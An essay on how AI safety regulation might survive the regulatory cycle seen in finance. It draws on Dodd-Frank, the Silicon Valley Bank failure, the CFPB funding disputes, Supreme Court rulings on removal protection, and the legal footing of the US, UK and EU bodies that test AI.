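# Designing AI safety rules to outlast the shock that produced them

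## Why financial rules tighten after a crisis and loosen later

In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the main US executive order on AI safety, less than fifteen months after his predecessor had signed it. The European Union adopted a broad AI law in 2024, then postponed its core provisions before they applied.

Governments tend to write strict financial rules just after a crash and weaken them during the next boom. Records of this pattern, which scholars call the regulatory cycle, go back three centuries. Economists call such rules procyclical because they loosen while risk is building and tighten after a crash. McDonnell (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, argues that this timing is backwards because lenders need restraint in a boom, when debt piles up, and slack after a crash, when credit is already scarce and new burdens can slow the recovery. Scholars disagree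 about which half of the cycle does more damage, and some think passing the crisis laws was the mistake.

### How the cycle runs

The cycle begins with a shock, such as the collapse of a large bank, that suddenly makes a danger plain to the public and lawmakers. Until then, bankers have most of the influence over banking policy. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in the 1960s. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake will organise, while a large group whose members each have a little at stake will not, even if its combined stake is bigger. Suppose a rule costs ten banks $50 million a year each and spares 100 million depositors an expected loss of $10 a year each. The public gains $1 billion a year and the banks lose $500 million. Yet every bank has good reason to pay a lobbyist to oppose the rule, and no depositor has reason to campaign for it, since each would benefit from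 the rule without helping to win it.

A crash upsets this arrangement for a while. People have lost jobs and savings, frauds from the boom come to light, and politicians find that siding with banks loses them votes. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, adds that the scattered public still needs "political entrepreneurs" to organise it. These are politicians who take on the work because a crisis makes it worthwhile. Once they have passed a law and the crisis recedes, the public disperses again and the better organised side recovers its usual advantage. In Coffee's account, equivocal implementation follows, then tepid enforcement, then erosion of the statute itself. He calls the whole cycle the Regulatory Sine Curve.

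Rules against systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure brings down others, are especially vulnerable to loosening. *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) argues that voters understand fraud and will defend laws against it, but nobody gets excited about the exact size at which a bank should face closer supervision. Almost everyone also likes easy credit. Even pension funds and unions, which usually represent investors' interests, may side with the banks if they think a rule will reduce lending and employment.

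Lobbying is only part of the explanation. Another part is availability bias, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which gives recent and vivid events too much weight and old ones too little. McDonnell says the bias affects regulators and bankers as well as voters. In a long boom, even the people who know most about crashes begin to discount them. In his speech *Booms and Busts and the Regulatory Cycle*, Barr (2025), a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, makes a similar point about short memories and adds that officials hesitate to restrain innovations that bring real benefits. He also considers a rule weakened if it stays the same while the business it governs changes.

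If financial rules loosen mainly because of organised money, a remedy has to shield regulators from it or build up a group to oppose it. If they loosen mainly because memories of the crisis fade, honest officials answering to honest voters would still relax them in good times, and only a mechanism that works even when nobody is alarmed would keep them in place.

### Ten booms and busts

*Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher 2018), an International Monetary Fund paper, is the broadest comparison of cases. It uses published histories of ten financial booms and crashes, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the Spanish housing collapse of the late 2000s, to examine how governments changed the rules during each boom and bust. In almost every case, deregulation came before the crash, usually concentrated in the last five years. Governments that professed to leave markets alone also subsidised credit, often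 for housing. After the crash, the ruling party lost power in all but one case, and its successors rebuilt the supervisory system, in most cases with new agencies.

Britain's Bubble Act of 1720 is the oldest and clearest case of this pattern, except that Parliament passed it before the crash. The Act required companies to get Parliament's approval before selling shares. Parliament passed it in June at the urging of the South Sea Company, which didn't want rivals competing for investors' money. The Act became an instrument of public anger only after the crash, and Parliament kept it for a century. Legislators, many of whom had invested in the new companies of the day, repealed it in June 1825, and a banking panic followed within months.

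Dagher also looked for quantitative evidence but found little good data. Staffing at US financial regulators fell almost continuously from the early 1990s, returning to its mid-1980s level by the mid-2000s, at the height of the credit boom. It rose again after 2008. The budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, flattened out during the technology boom of the late 1990s and jumped after the crash. Ireland was an exception. Its central bank's spending on staff kept rising through the boom while ministers openly promised light-touch regulation, so staffing can be a poor measure of how strictly regulators supervise. Dagher also compared countries using World Bank surveys taken between 2001 and 2011, and found that the more a banking crisis cost taxpayers, the more the country tightened its rules afterwards.

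Sweden fits the cycle least well. It deregulated before its banking crisis of the early 1990s, but supervision did not weaken and the backlash was mild, which Dagher tentatively attributes to good government and low corruption. If he is right, the cycle is a strong tendency that institutions can dampen.

Dagher took most of his cases from a well-known list of the greatest bubbles in history, so every boom in the study ended badly. This selection excluded booms that faded without a crash and crisis rules that stayed in force. The study is therefore good evidence that loosening usually comes before a famous crash, but much weaker evidence of how often rules written after a crisis fail to last.

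### From Dodd-Frank to Silicon Valley Bank

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, about two years after the worst of the global financial crisis. The Act placed banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, with higher capital requirements and regular stress tests, in which a bank works out whether it would survive a simulated downturn.

By 2018 nearly everyone, including Coffee, thought the $50 billion threshold for stricter standards was too low. With a fair number of votes from both parties, Congress raised it in stages to $250 billion, exempting around two dozen banks. The Federal Reserve could still apply the standards to particular banks above $100 billion. Coffee objected that year that Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the 2008 crisis, would have fallen within the exempted size range.

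So did Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology and life-science companies. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own 2023 review reports that the bank's parent company had $212 billion in assets when it failed, after tripling in size between 2019 and 2021. That implies roughly $70 billion in 2019, which was above the old threshold and far below the new one. The stricter standards applied to it only from July 2022, and it then repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals.

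Silicon Valley Bank had put its customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Because 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did. They withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on March 10.

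People still disagree about how much the 2018 law was to blame. The Fed's reviewers, working under Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's own managers first and slow supervisors second. They also blamed the Fed for responding to the 2018 law in a way that lowered standards and encouraged examiners to be less assertive. They found it hard to identify the root cause of the supervisors' slowness. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued instead that examiners already had considerable powers but had focused on the wrong things.

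Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, commissioned a review from an outside firm, Starling, and announced its first findings in September 2026. Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known of the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, and that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Randal Quarles, the vice chair who had carried them out, caused the delay in acting, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). It blamed an old culture of caution and confusion over who could decide. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the reviewers of trying to "rewrite history". A June letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had already noted that Quarles had taken part in events with Starling's co-founder, and that in 2018 he had called changing the Fed's supervisory culture the most consequential thing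 he would do. Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026) describes the September findings as an assessment of what three earlier government reviews had concluded.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Starling's finding concerns why supervisors were slow, and the reviews agree on this more than the political dispute suggests, since Barr's team also described unclear authority and a strong desire for consensus. The finding leaves open whether lighter requirements had allowed the bank to grow fragile. The dates support a modest version of that charge. After 2018 the bank faced weaker standards, and faced the strong ones later, than it would have under the 2010 threshold, though nobody has shown that the difference was decisive.

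The Fed, too, is still reconsidering its bank rules after the shock of 2023. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Bowman said the board would consider raising its fixed-dollar thresholds to account for inflation and growth, and would review how it sorts large banks into tiers.

### Five ways a rule loses effect

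Congress passed the 2018 law in an open vote, but most weakening of rules attracts less notice. Durability, meaning how long a rule keeps its effect, is what matters to the public, and a rule can lose its effect while its full text remains in force.

Repeal is the most obvious way to loosen a rule, and it can remove the whole rule or only exempt some firms. It often comes last, perhaps because it needs a majority and leaves a record. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from securities dealing, and Congress did not end that separation until 1999.

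Delaying a rule requires no majority. Dodd-Frank required regulators to curb bonuses that reward bankers for taking reckless risks. Regulators proposed rules in 2011 and circulated a new version in 2016, but had adopted neither by 2018. Coffee considers this failure the worst defeat of the whole reform. The Volcker Rule, which bars banks from speculating in securities on their own account, took effect in 2015, five years after the act.

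A legislature or an agency head can also weaken a rule without changing it, by cutting the money or staff used to enforce it. ABA Banking Journal's *Democrats demand Fed release info on bank supervision changes* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Bowman had sharply cut the Fed's supervision staff and told those who remained to concentrate on core financial risks. She may be right about the priorities, but a smaller staff will still examine less.

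Regulators can loosen a rule in practice by reinterpreting its words. The Federal Reserve loosened many of the Glass-Steagall prohibitions during the 1980s, so much less was left by the time Congress voted on repeal. In 2018, regulators similarly proposed dropping the Volcker Rule's presumption that a bank holding a security for less than 60 days was speculating.

Non-enforcement is the hardest kind of loosening to see from outside, because the rule, its official interpretation and the agency may all be unchanged. The SEC brought 15 new actions against public companies in the first half of fiscal 2018, 67 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to a count by Cornerstone Research and New York University that Coffee cites. Coffee does not think the fall reflects better behaviour by companies, but the figure alone cannot rule that out.

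### Four views of what makes rules last

Coffee proposes a permanent, independent watchdog, funded by a levy on the industry, whose members choose their successors and publicly criticise regulators who give way. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, who has studied what happens to American reforms after they pass, emphasises constituencies that gain from a rule and are organised enough to defend it. Andrew Haldane, a former chief economist of the Bank of England, has argued for simple limits, each defined by a single measurable threshold, because he thinks banks find complicated rules easier to game. Legal scholars who distrust laws written in haste favour scheduled review. McDonnell considers several forms of this, from rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them to automatic triggers that tighten a requirement when a published measure crosses a set value.

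## The case for independent funding and institutions

A regulator that needs a yearly vote for its budget has to win that vote even in good years, when the firms it supervises have the most to spend on lobbying and few voters are watching. If the president can also dismiss the regulator's head at will, a head who enforces an unpopular rule during a boom risks both the agency's budget and their own job. Insulation refers to legal features that protect a regulator's funding or leadership from current politicians. It usually combines funding that needs no yearly vote with for-cause protection, which lets a president dismiss an official for misconduct or neglect but not for disagreeing about policy.

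### Why insulation might work

Monetary policy is the best example. A central bank has to raise interest rates while the economy is growing, which is when borrowers and politicians least want it to. William Martin, who ran the Federal Reserve in the 1950s and 1960s, compared it to a chaperone who has the punch bowl removed just as the party warms up. McDonnell considers independence a critical part of the Fed's relative success at this. He concedes that the Fed did worse as a bank regulator, partly because its officials seem to have thought regulation less central to its identity. The same legal protections covered both jobs, so protection is not enough unless officials also want to act. Independence is therefore more useful against lobbying than against fading memory of the shock.

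After 2008 many governments moved away from regulatory independence. Politicians who had suddenly become interested in financial regulation wanted more direct control, and Congress made the Treasury secretary chair of the new council that coordinates US financial rules. McDonnell would have given that post to the chair of the Fed. He considers a separate budget one of the most important elements of independence. His main new example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act to police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer lending.

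The law professor Rachel Barkow argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that lawyers had focused too much on whether an agency's head can be fired. An agency can become timid or ineffective even if nobody can fire its head. She also looked at where an agency's money comes from, whether its staff can leave for well-paid jobs in the industry it regulates, whether other agencies can overrule it, whether state officials can enforce the same law, and whether it can publish findings that win it public support. Most of these features do not depend on for-cause protection against dismissal, which is important now that the Supreme Court has abolished that protection for most agency heads.

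Some statistical evidence suggests that insulated agencies last longer. The political scientist David Lewis, in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), traced US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that about six in ten had disappeared by the end of the period. In a 2004 article, he reported that agencies insulated from presidential control faced a lower risk of termination than others. Selection may explain part of the difference, since legislators probably insulate the agencies they care about most, and those agencies would have had stronger supporters anyway. Lewis also measured only whether agencies existed, so an agency that kept its name but stopped doing its work would count as a survivor.

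### Who pays and who sets the amount

Most federal agencies are funded by appropriations, sums that Congress votes to an agency, usually each year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025) explains that legislators can use appropriations to cut an agency's total funding, move money between its activities, or forbid it to work on a particular rule. Changing the underlying statute would take a separate law, whereas Congress has to deal with spending every year anyway. The yearly review makes an agency explain its work, but it also gives the industry a new chance each year to weaken a rule without repealing it.

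Many financial regulators instead charge the firms they oversee. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, spends the fees it collects from them without a vote in Congress. The SEC also collects fees, but Congress still decides how much it may spend, so it remains as exposed as a taxpayer-funded agency. Control over the amount protects a regulator more than the source of the money does.

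A regulator funded by fees may come to depend on its largest payers. Washington Mutual, a savings bank that collapsed in September 2008, had supplied between 12 and 15 per cent of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, according to a Senate investigation published in 2011. Lenders could also switch regulators, and take their fees with them, by changing the type of charter they held, as Countrywide did in 2007. Congress abolished the office in the Dodd-Frank Act. A fee on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, would fall on only a handful of companies, so each might pay a larger share of the regulator's revenue than Washington Mutual did. Making the fee compulsory, with a single regulator to collect it, would at least stop companies from choosing their regulator.

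Congress chose to fund the CFPB through transfers from the Federal Reserve. The bureau's director decides how much is reasonably necessary, and the Fed must provide it, up to a cap. Congress set the cap at 12 per cent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses. That came to $598 million in 2013 and, after yearly adjustments for wage growth, $823 million in 2025. The statute bars the appropriations committees of both houses from reviewing the transfers. No other US financial regulator has this arrangement, which avoids both a yearly appropriations vote and dependence on the industry.

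### How the CFPB's protections held up

For more than a decade the arrangement did what its designers wanted. In 2011, 44 Republican senators promised to block any nominee for director unless Congress weakened the bureau's independence, and the Senate did not confirm one until July 2013. Opponents introduced many bills to bring the bureau under appropriations, but none passed. Lenders argued in court that the funding was unconstitutional because it avoided Congress's power over spending, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument 7–2 in May 2024. The bureau's yearly draw on the Fed grew from $161 million in 2011 to $729 million in 2024.

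However, the Congressional Research Service found that the bureau's budget rose quickly until 2017, slowly until 2020 and quickly again until 2023, as its leadership changed. Mick Mulvaney, an acting director during Trump's first term, requested no money for one quarter of 2018 and ran the bureau on its savings. The Service suggests that the swings may come from the unusual funding combined with the director's sole control over the budget. Congress had given up its yearly vote on the budget and left the decision to one person. In 2020, the Supreme Court struck down the director's for-cause protection in *Seila Law*, which allowed the president to replace that person at any time.

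President Trump dismissed the director, Rohit Chopra, early in 2025 and put Russell Vought, the White House budget director, in charge. On February 8 Vought asked the Fed for $0, saying the bureau's reserves were large enough. In July, Congress lowered the cap from 12 per cent to 6.5 per cent in a budget law. The new cap was roughly $446 million at 2025 levels, far less than the bureau had drawn the year before. In October, Vought said on a podcast that he was trying to close the bureau and expected to succeed within a few months.

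By November the reserves were running out, and Vought obtained a legal opinion from the Justice Department. The statute requires the Fed to pay the bureau from its "combined earnings", and the department's lawyers read "earnings" as profit. Since late 2022, the Fed had been paying out more in interest than it took in, so on this reading it had no earnings for the bureau to request. Vought asked Congress for money instead and told a court that he did not know whether Congress would provide any.

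Three federal judges rejected the opinion. The first, Amy Berman Jackson, was already hearing a case that the bureau's staff union and several non-profit groups had brought in February 2025. She had issued an injunction that March to keep the bureau working until she decided the case. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), dated December 30, she ruled that Vought could not escape the injunction by declining to ask for money. She wrote that any shortfall would be the intended result of his own actions. The bureau requested and received funds on January 9.

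The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Edward Davila, gave the fullest answer to the Justice Department's argument. A private company's earnings may well mean its profits, but a central bank doesn't exist to make a profit and can operate at a loss. The department's lawyers had also subtracted only interest from revenue, and the result isn't profit in any ordinary sense. The Fed had kept paying the bureau through several loss-making years, and the bureau itself had told another court in 2024 that "combined earnings" meant income. Davila added that the new reading would tie the bureau's budget to interest rates and probably cut off its funding during economic upheaval, when consumers most needed the bureau. On March 13 he ordered the bureau to keep requesting whatever funding its director judged reasonably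 necessary.

In the third case, Oregon's attorney general led a suit by 22 attorneys general, who argued that state consumer protection relied on the bureau's complaints and data, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded* (2026). On September 25, Judge Ann Aiken ruled that the director has a duty to request funds, and that by refusing, Vought had tried to take over Congress's constitutional power of the purse. The National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* explains that she cancelled his decision but issued no injunction because the fiscal year was almost over.

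The courts held back mass layoffs as well, though less securely. The bureau's managers first planned to cut about 90 per cent of the staff. When an appeals court suspended part of Jackson's injunction in April 2025, they began mass dismissals immediately, and she stopped them again. A panel of the appeals court threw out the injunction in August, but the full court set aside the panel's decision in December. The managers then proposed a smaller cut that would leave 556 of an earlier 1,723 employees, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back To District Court While Retaining*. In June 2026 the full court refused to let them carry it out at once and returned the question to Jackson, without deciding how far a president may shrink an agency that Congress created. In July she approved an agreement between the bureau and the union that freezes the layoffs until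 the Senate confirms a permanent director, according to *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (Berry, 2026). Trump had nominated Brian Johnson, a former deputy director, in June. Vought's term ended on August 1, and the bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, took over from him.

The CFPB still has its money and has avoided mass dismissals, but its output has collapsed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on December 1, 2026, in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, that the bureau had closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations of firms and dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. It had started one new case since adopting its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. Between January 2025 and July 2026 it lost 679 employees, almost 40 per cent of the total, through retirements and voluntary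 departures, which no injunction could prevent. In May 2026 the bureau also announced that all employees would have to work from Washington. That order is on hold, but *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog* (Cai, 2026) described it as likely to drive resignations.

The bureau's leaders say that they are reducing the burden on business and respecting the limits of their legal authority. Choosing which cases to bring is also an ordinary power of an agency head, and voters had just elected a president who wanted fewer of them. But this loosened enforcement without changing the text of the rules, and the CFPB's funding did almost nothing to slow it. A court can order a director to ask for money but can't easily make him ask for a generous amount, and none of the funding rulings set how many firms the bureau had to examine. In the year to June 2026 the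 bureau also ended 16 of its existing orders early, although most of the firms had already paid what they owed, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift in the Bureau’s Regulatory*.

### The Supreme Court ends most protection from dismissal

A hostile director is less of a danger if a president cannot install one at will. During the twentieth century, Congress protected the members of many regulatory commissions from dismissal without cause, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud. In 2025 Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of misconduct, and the reason given in their dismissal letters was that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

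Slaughter sued and lost. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove the people who exercise it. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, imposes penalties and sues on behalf of the United States, and the majority considered all of this executive power. The dissenters warned that the same reasoning would apply to other agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

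On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried in August 2025 to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denied. In *Trump v. Cook* the Court voted five to four to leave her in office while her lawsuit continues. It held that governors keep their for-cause protection, and that Cook was entitled to notice of the charge and a chance to answer it. It did not decide whether the allegation, if true, would justify removing her. The majority relied on a long American tradition of keeping central banking separate from ordinary politics.

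Congress seems unable to use that exception by placing an AI regulator inside the Fed, where it placed the CFPB. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* highlights a sentence barring Congress from giving the Fed new regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, asked whether all of the Fed's existing powers would pass that test.

The Court left open how far Congress may protect lower-ranking officials or career civil servants, and it accepted that a body with no executive power may fall outside the rule. An organisation that only tested AI models and published the results might qualify. So might the watchdog that Coffee proposed for finance, which would rely mainly on public criticism. Both cases are uncertain because the majority declined to define where executive power ends.

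### The democratic objection

The majority's reasoning in *Slaughter* is also the main moral objection to insulation. Voters choose a president, and the president supervises officials. If officials whom the president cannot remove make bad decisions, voters have nobody to punish. The Congressional Research Service makes a milder version of this objection, that financial policy requires expertise but also involves political trade-offs that need democratic input. AI policy does too. Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but how much of that risk to accept in return for faster medical research is a question about values. Insulation could also let officials who took office in the panic after an AI disaster enforce a badly designed rule for years after the public had changed its mind.

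Defenders can reply that an insulated agency still has to obey the legislature. When Congress cut the CFPB's cap in July 2025, every member's vote was on the record, and no court blocked the cut. Vought tried to go much further without a vote. The judges who stopped him were defending a decision that elected representatives had made and not reversed. On this view, insulation forces politicians who want to weaken a rule to do so openly.

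I find no complete answer here to the worry about mistakes, though, because passing a law is hard.

Undoing a protection that an earlier Congress enacted takes a majority in both houses and a president's signature, so the earlier choice has an advantage whether or not it was wise. Supporters of insulation accept this because they expect more rules to fail through neglect than to outlive their usefulness. McDonnell, a supporter, nevertheless agreed with Republicans that a five-member commission should run the CFPB, so that its decisions would reflect more than one point of view. A commission would also have made it harder for one person to stop requesting the agency's funding, although after *Slaughter* a president could replace its members too.

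### What legislators can still use

Congress can still fund a regulator without voting on each payment, and the CFPB's troubles suggest how to write the provision. The statute required the Fed to transfer what the director thought necessary, and judges had to infer that the director must request the money. A law could instead guarantee the regulator a minimum sum, paid automatically every quarter, and require a request only for additional money. For an AI regulator, compulsory fees on developers could fund the minimum.

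Specific duties also protect an agency better than broad powers do. Jackson could protect the CFPB's staff because Dodd-Frank lists work that the bureau must do, and dismissing nearly everyone would have made that work impossible. She could enforce much less where the law left matters to the director's judgement. If a statute only permits an agency to examine frontier models, an unwilling head can examine none. A judge can tell whether the agency has complied if the statute requires it to test each model above a stated size and publish the results within 90 days. Someone also needs the right to sue. A union, several non-profit groups and the states all had a concrete interest in the CFPB's survival, but it is less obvious who would have one in the survival of an AI testing agency.

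States can enforce their own laws when a federal agency withdraws. *The CFPB Has Retreated, But the Consumer Financial Services Protection Enforcement Ecosystem*, a law firm's commentary in the National Law Review, argues that state officials and private lawyers are already taking up enforcement the CFPB has dropped, and predicts that Democratic gains in the November 2026 state elections will speed this up. But states are an imperfect substitute. GAO notes that supervision varies from state to state, and that the CFPB has stopped taking part in multistate examinations and withdrawn from joint enforcement with states. Congress could also override state AI laws entirely.

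A US president cannot dismiss foreign regulators. An American developer that wants European customers has to follow European rules regardless of changes in US policy, and may find it simplest to run the same tests everywhere. But foreign regulators answer to their own politicians, who may give up a rule in return for lower tariffs.

### How secure are the bodies that test AI?

Three public bodies do much of the official testing or supervision of frontier models, and none has the protections that Congress gave the CFPB.

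The Commerce Department set up the US body as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after President Biden's executive order on AI. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement laboratory, and Congress did not pass a statute to create it. Its money came through the laboratory's appropriation, and the spending law for 2024 allowed it up to $10 million, compared with the CFPB's $729 million. Developers gave it access to their models under voluntary agreements. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He directed it towards security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, the assessment of foreign AI systems, and resistance to what he considered burdensome foreign regulation. He needed nobody's permission to make these changes. The centre survived a change of government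 that ended the order behind it, which suggests that officials found its work useful, but a secretary who disagreed could have closed it just as easily.

Britain's institute has had more money but little more legal protection. Rishi Sunak's government launched it in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament, and they control its budget and remit because it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, it has relied on companies' consent to test their models before release.

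The European AI Office has a much stronger legal basis. The European Commission, the EU's executive, established it within its digital policy department by a decision in January 2024. The EU's AI Act then gave the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because these powers are set in legislation, a new commissioner can't abolish them by announcement. But the office is not a separate agency. The Commission also promotes European industry, negotiates with Washington over trade and proposes changes to the Act, so pressure over any of these can affect the people who supervise models.

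The office also relies on the EU's general budget, but legislators could charge developers of the largest models for their own supervision. The EU's Digital Services Act already does this with the largest online platforms, which pay a yearly fee capped at 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income.

For CAISI and the British institute, a more modest reform might suit better. McDonnell and his colleague Daniel Schwarcz have proposed "regulatory contrarians", bodies attached to a regulator but meaningfully independent of it. They make no rules, but look for risks the regulator is missing and try to persuade it to take them seriously. The testing institutes already have the expertise for this role and, like the contrarians, lack formal power. A statute could give them the independence they need by guaranteeing several years' funding and requiring them to publish their results. They would still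 depend on developers for access. If Congress let CAISI demand access and punish refusal, its tests would be harder to avoid, but it would then be exercising executive power, and after *Slaughter* the president could dismiss its head.

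## The case for groups with a stake in keeping the rules

Legal protection preserved the CFPB's funding but could not make its leaders use it. Patashnik instead looks for durability in the people and companies that live under a law. He argues that a reform lasts if it changes them so much that they would lose something by going back, which makes them a constituency for keeping it.

### How a reform acquires defenders

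*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) examines why some reforms that Congress passed for the general public lasted and others did not. In his review, *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman (2008), a former head of federal procurement policy, calls such reforms the hardest kind to achieve, because they lack powerful backers and often have powerful opponents. AI safety rules belong in the same category.

Airline deregulation is the great success among these reforms. Until 1978 a federal board protected airlines from competition. Congress opened the market and set a date for abolishing the board, so the airlines lost the office they would have lobbied to bring the old system back. They then rebuilt their businesses around competition, and those that couldn't adapt merged or went under. Each passenger gained too little to organise, but the reform didn't depend on their support, because the industry that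 might have reversed it had changed. Patashnik calls this turnover among interest groups "creative destruction", according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Sustaining Health Care Reform*.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 was just as celebrated and fared much worse. It cut tax rates and paid for the cuts by closing loopholes, but it did not change how Congress writes tax bills or who lobbies on them. Loopholes soon returned. President George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed, pushed for some of them.

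Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), generalise from these cases to describe policy feedback, the process by which a law changes the politics around it. In the simplest kind, a law provides money or services that people would resent losing. A law can also change how people see themselves, as the GI Bill did for the veterans it sent to college, or give officials enough authority to make the policy work. These effects are not automatic. The original Social Security law began taxing wages in 1937 but postponed pensions until 1942, and by the late 1930s it was losing popularity to a rival programme that paid immediately. Congress rescued it in 1939 by moving the first payments up to 1940 and making them more generous.

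Even people who gain from a law may turn against it. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to add prescription drug cover to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, and to charge the richest of them up to $800 a year extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the full $800. Support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who had the most to gain, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

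### Why Dodd-Frank had weak support

When Dodd-Frank passed, large majorities of voters, including six in ten Republicans, wanted tighter bank regulation. Patashnik and Zelizer thought this support would not protect the law for long. The public's gain had the weakness Olson described. It would also arrive slowly, and voters could not point to a crash the law had prevented. They also expected the law's origin in a crisis to count against it, because once markets were booming, opponents could present it as an answer to an old emergency.

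The act also left its opponents' power intact. Congress wrote a framework and told regulators to fill in the details, which gave the industry hundreds of decisions to lobby over. In the first three months of 2011, 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on the act. By September 2013 regulators had missed 61 per cent of the 280 rule-making deadlines that had passed. Congress had also divided the work among existing agencies, some of which were rivals. Barney Frank, one of the law's two main sponsors, wanted to merge the regulators of securities and derivatives, but allies of the farm lobby wanted to keep the derivatives regulator separate because it also oversees trading in crops.

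Patashnik and Zelizer looked for signs that banks were changing, as airlines had, in ways that would be expensive to undo. They found some evidence of this in large banks' preparations to separate certain trading operations from ordinary banking. But bills to remove that requirement were already before Congress, and the industry seemed to want a weaker law that kept enough supervision to give it political cover. This fits what happened in 2018, when Congress kept the Dodd-Frank Act but exempted many of the banks it had covered.

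*After Dodd-Frank*, a later study of how regulators carried out the act, gives a more optimistic account. It finds that attention to the law's goals lasted longer than usual, and that a new network of organisations stopped the largest firms from dominating the rule-making. An earlier draft of the study emphasises small advocacy groups and their expertise. Unlike ordinary depositors, these groups could read a proposed rule of several hundred pages and respond to it. Their success suggests that a constituency can consist of a few dozen specialists if someone pays their salaries. But they did not prevent the 2018 rollback, and an advocacy group that depends on donations can lose funding as attention fades.

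### What the survival statistics show

Case studies can explain how a reform lasted, but a researcher who picks famous successes and failures may find a pattern that holds only for those cases. Several political scientists have therefore measured how long large numbers of laws or programmes survived.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, tested whether the likelihood that Congress would amend a significant law depended on conditions at passage, such as whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, or on later political conditions, court decisions and features of the law. Laws written by strong, unified coalitions lasted longer in their original form than laws written by diverse ones. Laws that drew more opposing votes were also more likely to be amended. According to a report on their follow-up project in the grant database Grantome,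 less complex laws lasted longer too.

These findings give conflicting predictions about how long Dodd-Frank would last. Democrats controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency in 2010, which should have made the law more durable. But it passed largely on party lines and ran to about 2,300 pages.

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, studied federal programmes rather than laws. They traced every domestic programme that Congress created between 1971 and 2003, and counted restructurings and cuts as well as terminations. A programme had about a 1 per cent chance of being terminated in each of its first ten years, or roughly one in ten over the decade, and the risk then slowly declined. The risk was higher when the parties' shares of seats in Congress had changed a good deal since the programme began, as can happen when its sponsors lose an election.

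In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa summarises a book he wrote with Nathaniel Birkhead, for which they classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years. Bills to repeal a law were less likely to pass than any other kind. Successful repeals usually came within ten years of the original law, when a united party had just returned to power after a long absence. They found little sign that legislators repealed laws because the laws had failed. Washington Monthly's *Repeal-Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) warned Democrats that a law passed without Republican votes would be an early target for repeal.

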